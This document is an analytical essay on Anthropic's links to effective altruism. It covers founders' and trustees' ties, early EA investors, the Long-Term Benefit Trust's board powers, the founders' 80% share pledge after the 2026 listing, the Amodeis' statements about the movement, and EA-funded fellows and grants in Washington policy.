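Dario Amodei had known people in the movement for a decade by then. He joined Karnofsky's 2011 call with Jaan Tallinn and later advised Open Philanthropy. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls a car journey he and Amodei spent discussing how to investigate which causes could do the most good, when both were doctoral students. That is very close to the question that led to GiveWell, although they could have discussed it without being part of the movement.

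The interest in giving also came up in hiring. Stock (2026) reports in *Effective Altruism's big payday* that a former employee remembers an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, but wasn't sure whether the job depended on it. This is one man's memory of one interview, but if other candidates got the same question, it would have favoured people who already thought like effective altruists, whether or not anyone intended that.

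### Karnofsky and Carlsmith

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. He had built Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, and was already married to Anthropic's president when the company was founded. Many of Open Philanthropy's grantees studied Anthropic while he worked there.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Anthropic's listing papers count about 264,500 stock options and unvested or newly vesting shares held by Daniela Amodei's husband as part of her holding. At the offering price of $83 a share, his options and shares would be worth up to $22 million, minus what he must pay to exercise the options. Her own holding is about 900 times larger.

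Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, followed from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. He had worked at Open Philanthropy full time since the beginning of 2019 and came to lead a team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he recalls a summary of what they were testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team published reports on when powerful AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, how much it could change the economy and whether it might seize power. Carlsmith wrote several of the reports on whether AI might seize power.

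These two moves are stronger evidence of a tie than a conference visit. Karnofsky had identified with the movement in print, and both men had spent years helping to shape its largest funder's views on AI. But they joined a company that was already four years old and had its own leaders.

Nobody has published a count of the effective altruists at Anthropic. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes the company's newly rich employees as open effective altruists, effective altruists "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement. The "hiding" category makes the description impossible to disprove, since an employee who denies being an effective altruist could be hiding it.

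### Small early investments, large stakes

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both were among effective altruism's largest donors. Later that year, the company received about $500 million from FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, would soon become the movement's most notorious donor. All three investments came within a year of Anthropic's founding. Other investors in the first round, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had no comparable role in effective altruism.

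Even if everyone in the first round counts as an effective altruist, that round and FTX's investment come to less than half of one per cent of the money Anthropic had raised by October 2026. The total was then $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a rationalist blogger's commentary on the company's listing papers.

Most of the rest came from ordinary commercial sources. Shultz lists Silicon Valley venture firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the largest private investors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Amazon alone has committed up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on Anthropic reaching agreed milestones. These companies sell computing power or compete in AI, so they have obvious reasons to want a stake in Anthropic that are unrelated to charity.

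Early investors get much more of a company for their money, however. FTX got roughly 8% of Anthropic for $500 million. In the spring of 2026, investors paid $45.7 billion for shares convertible into 776 million ordinary shares, about 4.6% of the company. The effective altruist donors supplied little of Anthropic's capital, but they supplied it when the company had no product and a few hundred million dollars could fund it for years.

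The published record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have found that money elsewhere. If it would have, the movement's donors displaced investors who cared less about safety, which was Tallinn's aim. If not, they helped create one of the leading competitors in a race that many of them feared.

FTX's stake no longer connects Anthropic to anyone in the movement. The bankruptcy estate sold shares to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment, though that sum seems to cover only the first and larger of two sales that year. The money went towards repaying FTX's creditors. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, 8% of Anthropic would have been worth $120 billion, although shares issued in the meantime would have diluted the stake.

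Moskovitz has given up any personal profit from his investment. He and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025, Pollard reports, but their spokesperson did not name it. Tallinn was still among the early investors who stood to gain from the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

### How the trust chooses the board

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's founders gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust part of the job of protecting that purpose, while OpenAI's founders gave the job of protecting a similar mission to a non-profit board.

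Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Before the listing, the board had seven seats. The trust could fill four of them, ordinary shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that one of the trust's seats had been empty since May. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

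The seven founders own only about 10% of Anthropic, but when it went public, a company they jointly own received a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. These special votes will end once most of the founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

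Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A trust that management can overrule is a weaker safeguard than one that only its own members can dissolve. In October 2026, the writer loops complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a related voting agreement, either of which might limit whom the trustees can appoint. Loops thought that a company claiming to act for humanity should let the public see who controls it. Anthropic could reply that few private companies publish such agreements, though it is also unusual among them in saying that its product might kill everyone.

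### Who the trustees were, and who they are now

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began with strong links to effective altruism. Its first members included Jason Matheny, who had shown Toby Ord how to compare charities, and Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on AI. Both left before 2025, and the three trustees who remained at the start of that year all had ties to the movement or to charities it supports.

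| Trustee | Background | Early 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly at GiveWell | Yes | Yes, as chair |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has funded | Yes | No |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes | No |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | No | Yes |
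| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | No | Yes |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | No | Yes |

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the current members. A fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who own no shares can still have a personal interest in the company they supervise, such as the prospect of a senior job there.

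In early 2025, a critic could reasonably say that people from effective altruism circles chose a large part of Anthropic's board. Robinson was then running the movement's central organisation. By October 2026, Shah was the only trustee known to have worked for one of the movement's organisations.

The trust's choice of directors is also weak evidence of effective altruist control. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, who worked in Donald Trump's first White House. The trustees could have picked AI safety researchers but mostly picked experienced executives.

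This change may worry people who care about AI safety more than it reassures critics of effective altruism. The registration document describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the current four built a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Someone who runs a central bank well can judge whether managers are honest, but may have trouble telling whether a safety test was good enough.

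### What the founders could give away

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). According to Stock, Dario Amodei described the pledge in January 2026 as 80% of their wealth. The difference is small for now, because nearly all of their wealth is probably in the company. The difference would matter if a founder sold shares and the proceeds grew elsewhere.

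Based on the listing papers, the pledge is worth about $112 billion, which is also the figure Pollard reports. Lichtenberg gives the seven founders' holdings, which range from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244.2 million for Tom Brown and total about 1.69 billion. At $83 each, those shares are worth $140 billion, and the pledge covers 80% of that. The estimate leaves out Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, because the filing doesn't disclose his stake.

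Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed just over $1 billion in 2025 and expected to give $2 billion in 2026. The founders' pledge equals roughly 110 years of its giving at the 2025 rate, or 56 years at the rate expected for 2026. The pledge is about fourteen times the $8 billion Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

Comparing yearly amounts is fairer, since nobody expects the founders to give everything at once. The table spreads their gifts over twenty years and does not count any growth in the money they have not yet given.

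| Price per share | Founders' shares | 80% of them | Giving per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90, the spring 2026 funding round | $99 billion | $79 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $83, the offering price | $140 billion | $112 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $120, about the price on 4 December 2026 | $202 billion | $162 billion | $8.1 billion |

Even the lowest figure in the table is twice what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. The range is wide, though, because the share price has moved so much since the listing. It rose on the first day, fell below the offering price within a week, and was about 45% above the offering price in early December.

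The founders also could not sell that many shares quickly at the market price. The pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, compared with 980 million in the base offering. If they all tried to sell in one year, they would probably push the price down and leave less for charity.

Some of the money might go to AI safety, but nobody has said how much. If the founders gave $5.6 billion a year and 15% of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $840 million a year from seven people. By the rough estimate for 2025, it received about $413 million from all donors. The 15% is about the share of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants that went to technical safety research.

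### What is binding and what is only promised

Anthropic's charitable promises take several forms, and some of them are much firmer than others.

Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, into *donor-advised funds*. These are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. He still votes the shares, but Lichtenberg reports that he no longer owns them. The amount is small compared with the pledge, but the gift is complete.

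The company has also created a Public Benefit Fund for 5% of its shares, about 847 million, which would be worth $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) made the commitment subject to shareholders' approval and said that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund may give to charities or directly to people, including workers who lose their jobs to AI. It may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

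Anthropic wholly owns this fund, so the fund is not an independent charity like Open Philanthropy. The company chose this arrangement for flexibility, but outsiders will have to trust it to judge which people its products have harmed and how much help they should get.

About half of the employees take part in a programme that matches their gifts of shares. According to the announcement that Token Runner quotes, the pledges, the matching and the new fund will together dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to the public good. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledge for about 8%. The remaining 7%, worth nearly $100 billion at the offering price, should come from staff gifts and company matching. Employees as a group would then be almost as important to charities as the founders.

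The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth is the largest promise but among the least certain. The announcement mentions no deadline, list of recipients or penalty for a founder who changes their mind. People who sign Giving What We Can's pledge are in the same position, so this is normal for such pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have succeeded in giving away their fortunes.

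It is just as uncertain who will receive the money. Peter Singer hopes it will greatly reduce extreme poverty, and people who work on animal welfare expect new donors too. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. A founder could keep the pledge without giving to any cause that most effective altruists would choose. The pledge is therefore good evidence that a founder is committed to giving, but only modest evidence of a commitment to effective altruism.

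### The argument about conflicts of interest

On the day Anthropic listed, the magazine AI Frontiers published Connor Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). It argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. The charge about handing over the future concerns what effective altruists value. The numbers make it easier to assess the charge of closeness, which is about what they stand to lose.

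A ban on building superhuman AI would remove much of the future profit that investors in Anthropic have paid for. If news of a ban halved the share price from $83, the founders' pledge would lose $56 billion in value, and the staff's gifts would shrink too. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible could then see the ban as a choice between a lower risk of catastrophe and money for many more malaria nets.

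Giving the money away therefore does not remove the conflict. The pledge reduces what each founder can gain personally, although the 20% a typical founder would keep is still worth about $4 billion. But it also gives the recipients a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. Earlier critics on the EA Forum had the same worry, and the listing has made the sums much larger.

Stock also argues that utilitarians find it easy to convince themselves that what benefits them benefits everyone. That is a risk for anyone who reasons about consequences, and Sam Bankman-Fried is a costly example from effective altruism. But the risk doesn't show that a particular judgement is wrong. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic may still be right that the world is safer with the company than without it, and a critic would need to answer that claim directly.

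Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration document as saying that the company must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals. That process of self-improvement is the main reason Tallinn gave for fearing AI. Mowshowitz also thinks the document plays down the danger and what the company would sacrifice for safety. A document meant to sell shares is likely to do that, which is a reason to judge Anthropic by its conduct as well.

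### Why people join anyway

Anthropic responds that it is creating a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants to show that a careful AI company can succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety too. If this works, a safety-minded person does more good inside a leading company than outside it, but if other companies copy the products without the caution, that person has mainly helped to speed up the race.

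Carlsmith's move is a good test of that reasoning because he took the danger seriously. In his published work on power-seeking AI, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2070 at more than 10%. He took a job helping to design Claude's character, including the document that describes how the model should think and behave. It is fairly clear why this would attract someone who had spent years asking whether an AI might seek power over people. Somebody at Anthropic will decide what values to aim for in Claude, and a person with his knowledge might choose better than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

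This case for joining doesn't require Anthropic to be good for the world overall. A doctor who works in a badly run prison can help the patients without approving of the prison. The comparison no longer holds if a new employee also makes the company more capable or more respectable. Carlsmith is less of an outsider now that he works at Anthropic, but other researchers might decide the company deserves their trust because he was known as a careful one.

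Carlsmith describes an early goal of his old team at Open Philanthropy, which was to explain its views on AI in enough detail that a thoughtful reader who distrusted the staff could still check those views and find the mistakes. The team modeled this on GiveWell's public reports on malaria nets. Readers can judge an argument like that without knowing who paid for it, but they cannot judge a trust agreement they haven't seen or a safety decision that a company explains only in general terms in the same way.

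Carlsmith showed his post about the move to communications staff at both organisations before he published it. To his credit, he disclosed this, and he said that he was speaking only for himself. The episode suggests that a job at a large company can make a person more careful about what they say in public, even when nobody orders them to be quiet.

Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their stake and Coefficient Giving's new rule on its AI shares both reduce the conflict, but neither covers Anthropic's founders or employees, who will have far more to give. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But a hundred donors with shares in the same company would be much less independent of each other than they look.

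### The critics inside the circle

Anthropic has ties to effective altruism, but not everyone with similar beliefs approves of the company. Tallinn, who led its first funding round, has since backed a ban on superintelligence. If governments adopted one, his investment in Anthropic could lose much of its value. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety has received Open Philanthropy money, has warned in AI Frontiers that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs.

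Others in AI safety have also attacked the company, whether or not they have ties to effective altruism. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

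These people are good evidence that the movement and the company don't act as a single group. They are weaker evidence against the argument that conflicts of interest will keep the people with the most to lose quietest. Coxon had already left when he spoke at the protest, and Tallinn was rich before Anthropic existed, so both had less to lose by speaking out than a researcher whose next grant may come from an Anthropic employee.

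It is too early to tell whether groups that criticise Anthropic, or campaign for a ban that would hurt it, can still raise money from people who own its shares, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027.

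## What Anthropic's leaders say about effective altruism, checked against the record

Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed the move to Fortune (2025), which reported that he would help shape the company's safety strategy. In a Wired article that March, his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism".

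Many effective altruists found this absurd, and some called it a lie. The best-known complaint is *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, posted on the EA Forum by the pseudonymous user burner2 (2025). Its title echoes the statement OpenAI's board made when it fired Sam Altman.

In the argument that followed, people mixed up three questions: whether a person identifies as an effective altruist today, whether she ever took part in the movement, and whether her company has ties to it. Someone can truthfully say she doesn't identify with the movement and still give readers the wrong idea about her past or her company.

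### The statements, from 2023 to the listing

Her brother Dario had already rejected the label in July 2023, eight months after FTX failed, as a guest on The New York Times' podcast episode *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023). According to Shultz, he said he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

Daniela Amodei told Wired that she wasn't the expert on effective altruism. She said "I don't identify with that terminology" and that her impression was of "a bit of an outdated term". The same article quoted Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and works on Claude's character. Askell, who used to be married to William MacAskill, said she had "definitely" met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

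In a later press profile, Daniela gave a friendlier answer. She said some people "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation, and that she would think about it more in that way.

She didn't mention effective altruism in a talk to business students at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, but nobody asked her about it. She told the students that she had started out in global health because it felt wrong that being born in America had given her basic things other people lacked. She moved on because she wasn't having as much impact as she wanted. An effective altruist might well describe a career that way, but so might many other people who have worked in global health.

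Dario has kept to his position. In September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had insisted in press interviews, including one with Vanity Fair, that he wasn't a member of the movement. "Member" is their word, and he may have put it differently. The movement has no membership list, so almost anyone in it could truthfully say they weren't a member.

Hours before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Daniela joked on stage that many people had called the company "weird". Nolan reports that she said it differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. The next day, Stock wrote that Dario denied any current affiliation with effective altruism.

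### What Dario Amodei did before the movement had a name

Dario Amodei has the longest record of the three. Shultz, citing a New York Times investigation, dates Dario's involvement with GiveWell to 2008. Dario introduced himself in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)* as a Princeton physics student who thought it important to give away a significant part of his income. GiveWell published the post in June 2010, after its staff had discussed the donation decision with him several times.

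He was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked to prevent tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated children in Africa. He couldn't decide just by counting deaths, because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. If it is twice as bad, the tuberculosis group could prevent half as many deaths with the money and still do as much good. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group at first but later changed his mind.

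Shultz finds it alienating to put numbers on lives like this. The method is very close to how effective altruists choose between charities, and Dario was using it publicly a year and a half before the Oxford group voted on a name.

burner2 reports that Dario was also the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and that Askell was the 67th. If the numbers follow the order of joining, he signed in the pledge's first year and she signed at around the end of it. The signatures are good evidence that both took part in what became effective altruism, but the pledge was then only about poverty, so they reveal nothing about what either thought of AI.

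Dario stayed in touch with the effective altruism circle after it took that name. Coefficient Giving still hosts GiveWell's notes of a December 2012 conversation with him and seven others, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. Dario later advised Open Philanthropy while sharing a house with Karnofsky.

None of this contradicts what he said in 2023. He may have changed his mind, or he may have liked the charities but never the name. He also told listeners more by saying he was sympathetic to a lot of effective altruism than he would have with a flat denial. But most people who heard that answer would probably picture an interested outsider, not one of the first few dozen people to sign the movement's best-known pledge.

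### Three claims in Daniela Amodei's answer

Her statement "I don't identify with that terminology" is a claim about how she sees herself, and nobody has shown that it is false. The profile in which she made the comparison with politics reports that neither sibling had ever publicly embraced the label.

The main evidence against her is her 2017 wedding website, where she and Karnofsky said they were "both excited about effective altruism" and gave a definition close to MacAskill's. The page is good evidence of what she believed, at least in 2017, though her marriage alone would not be. Still, people can be excited about an idea without adopting its label, and she gave the Wired interview about eight years later.

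Her claim that she is "not the expert" is harder to defend. It may be literally true, since her husband, Karnofsky, knows more about effective altruism than she does. But people usually say this to suggest that they know little about a subject, and she knew a good deal. The wedding page shows that she could define effective altruism accurately, and in another podcast interview she recalled that her brother had been "a very early GiveWell fan", in 2007 or 2008.

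The claim that effective altruism was "a bit of an outdated term" is the easiest for outsiders to check. It was wrong as a description of the movement, since the Centre for Effective Altruism, the EA Forum and the EA Global conferences all still used the name in 2025.

The remark makes more sense if she was thinking of people she knew. After FTX collapsed, some effective altruists dropped the name while still promoting the ideas. If her friends and colleagues had done the same, the term might well have sounded outdated to her. But a name that people drop after a scandal has become unpopular, and by calling it outdated she avoided saying why.

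There is much less evidence that Daniela took part in the movement than that her brother did. Both reportedly began donating to GiveWell in their twenties. At Stanford she described jobs in global health, in politics, at the payments company Stripe and at OpenAI, none of them at an effective altruist organisation.

| Person | Identifies as an effective altruist now? | Reported part in the movement |
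|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Says no | GiveWell guest post, early pledge, advice to Open Philanthropy |
| Daniela Amodei | Says no | Donations to GiveWell, enthusiasm on the 2017 wedding page |
| Amanda Askell | Didn't say in the Wired quotation | Early pledge |

### Is effective altruism a "theme" of Anthropic?

Askell's answer was about the company. She said she had met effective altruists there, which made it sound as if she had never been one, although she didn't say so. One critic on the EA Forum thought a reader who knew nothing else would picture a company like Google, where you might occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. That picture would have been wrong in March 2025, because many of Anthropic's early staff and trustees had ties to the movement.

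burner2 adds that Anthropic had hired someone to lead work on the welfare of AI models, a subject that few people outside effective altruism discuss, and that its first stated value was to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". These two points are weaker. Philosophers can wonder whether a machine could suffer without belonging to any movement, and a lot of technology companies say they are working for humanity.

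More evidence about the culture appeared when the company went public. According to Shultz, the writer Jasmine Sun spoke to dozens of employees and found that the listing mostly got them talking about where to donate their shares. But those conversations took place more than a year and a half after Askell's remark, when the staff had suddenly come into a lot of money. People can also be generous without being effective altruists, although some employees have reportedly suggested they will give to organisations close to the movement.

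The most useful description comes from an Anthropic employee who joined the argument on the EA Forum. The employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", but thought it vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. This is one person's impression, and employees have reasons to defend their employer. But the employee also wrote that the Wired quotations, taken alone, gave "a pretty misleading picture", and someone who only wanted to protect Anthropic would have been unlikely to say that.

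On this description, whether effective altruism is a "theme" of the company depends on what you compare it with. Askell had signed the pledge when the movement was tiny, and compared with Giving What We Can, an AI company that sells software to businesses would hardly seem effective altruist. Wired's readers were more likely to compare Anthropic with Google or Microsoft, and by that standard her answer was misleading, though she may not have noticed that their comparison was different from hers.

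### The argument over candour

burner2 didn't object to the Amodeis' refusal of the label, or think that Anthropic had to present itself as an effective altruist company. The complaint was that its leaders had suggested there were no strong ties when there were. They could simply have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by the movement's principles. burner2 suspected that the company had decided to distance itself because some people disliked the name, and found this worrying because the facts were so easy to check. If Anthropic was evasive about those, burner2 would trust it less when more was at stake.

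Some defenders blamed the way the press works. Wired printed 44 words from the two women on the subject, presumably out of much longer conversations, and the employee pointed out how hard it is to look good when a journalist is searching for your most hypocritical remark. Another defender noted that the article described Anthropic's links to the movement, so readers had the context and would take the quotations to mean that Anthropic was not an effective altruist organisation.

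This defends the article well but only partly defends the people in it, because the reporter supplied the context. Daniela may have told Wired more about her connections than it printed. But "outdated" would still be an inaccurate description of the movement, because her husband had until recently been running its main funder.

The wedding website caused a separate quarrel about privacy. Several people thought it was unfair to use it against her. One of them had tried to hire leaders for effective altruist organisations and said some candidates had refused because they didn't want strangers on the forum criticising their personal lives. Others answered that people were comparing what she told a reporter with what she had once published about the same subject, not criticising her marriage, and that the president of a leading AI company should expect such comparisons.

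The critics have the stronger case here, as long as they use the page only to show what she knew and believed in 2017. It would be unfair to treat a cheerful line on a wedding website as a lifelong commitment.

Another defence is that Anthropic's leaders may really disagree with the movement. The employee noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with effective altruism. Leaders of a company that some effective altruists want to stop have a respectable reason not to call themselves effective altruists. But neither sibling gave this reason in the statements journalists have quoted. Dario's "a lot of it" implies that he rejects some of effective altruism, but he didn't say which part. Daniela called the term outdated without saying that the ideas behind it were mistaken.

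She could also have kept her distance from the movement without pretending to know little about it or hiding her connection to it. Another critic drafted answers she could have given. In one, she says that her husband is prominent in effective altruist circles, that her own involvement is limited to giving some of her income to effective charities, and that her work is about making AI safe. The critic was guessing at the details, but a reply like that would have taken her only a few seconds longer.

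Some people on the forum cared more about what Anthropic owed the movement. They argued that the company had found staff and early money in the movement, and that if everyone who benefits from it keeps quiet, fewer people will support it. Others replied that Anthropic gives a great deal back through its safety research and its founders' promise to donate most of their shares. Those contributions may be a fair exchange, but they don't correct a misleading answer about the company's origins.

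Daniela's later comparison with politics was much better. She still refused the label, but she acknowledged sharing some of the movement's ideas, which she hadn't done in the Wired quotations. Forum users disagreed about why she had changed her answer. One thought people had laughed at the Wired quotations so much that Anthropic couldn't keep saying the same thing, but also thought the new answer was more accurate.

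The comparison suits her better than it would suit her brother. Someone who agrees with a party on many issues but never joined it can fairly say she has no affiliation. Dario is more like someone who signed up in the party's first year and later advised its largest donor. He can truthfully say that he has left, or that he never liked the party's name, but "I share some of their ideas" would leave out most of his involvement.

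burner2 was right that the Wired answers gave a misleading impression of Anthropic's ties, although most of what the two women said was literally defensible. It is less clear that anyone should therefore distrust the company about safety. An executive who plays down an awkward connection in an interview might still report a dangerous test result honestly, especially if dozens of colleagues have seen it. But outsiders could check her answer about effective altruism in an afternoon, and they can't do that with most of what Anthropic tells them about its models.

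## Washington: the label as a political attack

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. At the time, reporters used the term "effective altruism" mainly to explain who funded whom. By September 2026, the Defense Department was using it as an insult, and a memo circulating in the White House named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network.

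### Fellows in Congress

The specialists were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This non-profit takes people with technical knowledge, gives them about ten weeks of part-time policy training, and then pays them to work in a government office or think tank for a year or two. A 1970 law allows this. Lazzaro (2023) summarises Politico's findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators leading the chamber's work on AI, two Republicans and a Democrat, each had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

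Politico also tied the fellows to an influence network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain technology companies. That effect on Congress was an inference, although the placements themselves were factual.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had always run the programme independently, although Open Philanthropy had incubated it and given almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows. He also said that fellows and their hosts chose what the fellows worked on, and that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes.

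Even if all of that is true, Horizon could still have changed policy, because a funder doesn't need to give orders to people who already agree with it. The best evidence would be a bill that came out differently because of a fellow. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes a possible case. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow helped shape it.

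According to the same article, nine fellows were in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still calls the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows may work on policies that matter to their funder. His objection does not depend on anyone having told a fellow what to write.

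### RAND and Biden's executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government for decades, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government.

Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year, in gifts of $5.5 million and $10.5 million. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates the larger gift to October, the month Biden signed the order. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts as he chose. He was then also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Open Philanthropy, the smaller gift was recommended by Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute when Holden Karnofsky criticised it in 2012.

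A RAND spokesperson said RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions of the executive order, while Politico reported "substantial" written drafts. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". RAND's influence on the order is well supported, but that alone does not show impropriety, since governments go to think tanks for advice.

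Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, made that argument in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. He complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone" and said his centre had not worked on the order or known about it. He also thought the links were unsurprising, because effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI security, and anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some.

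The following September, Senator Ted Cruz repeated the reporting as an accusation in a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. He demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, and he linked the order to what he called a censorship campaign by the Biden administration. Cruz had some good evidence, including that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had given Congress. But he also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That was wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

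The critics Politico cited feared that the network would spare AI companies from regulation, while Cruz thought it was bringing in regulation that the largest companies wanted. The grants and job histories don't show who was right, because both accounts depend on what the people involved were trying to achieve.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses documents from the Biden White House to report that Matheny, while working there, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White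 House staff. The newspaper cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them.

### "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a much broader claim. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes a post that November in which Sacks argued that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups that effective altruist billionaires paid for. ("Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.)

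Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. The funding is concentrated, but much of it paid for technical research and training, which influence public opinion only indirectly. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks.

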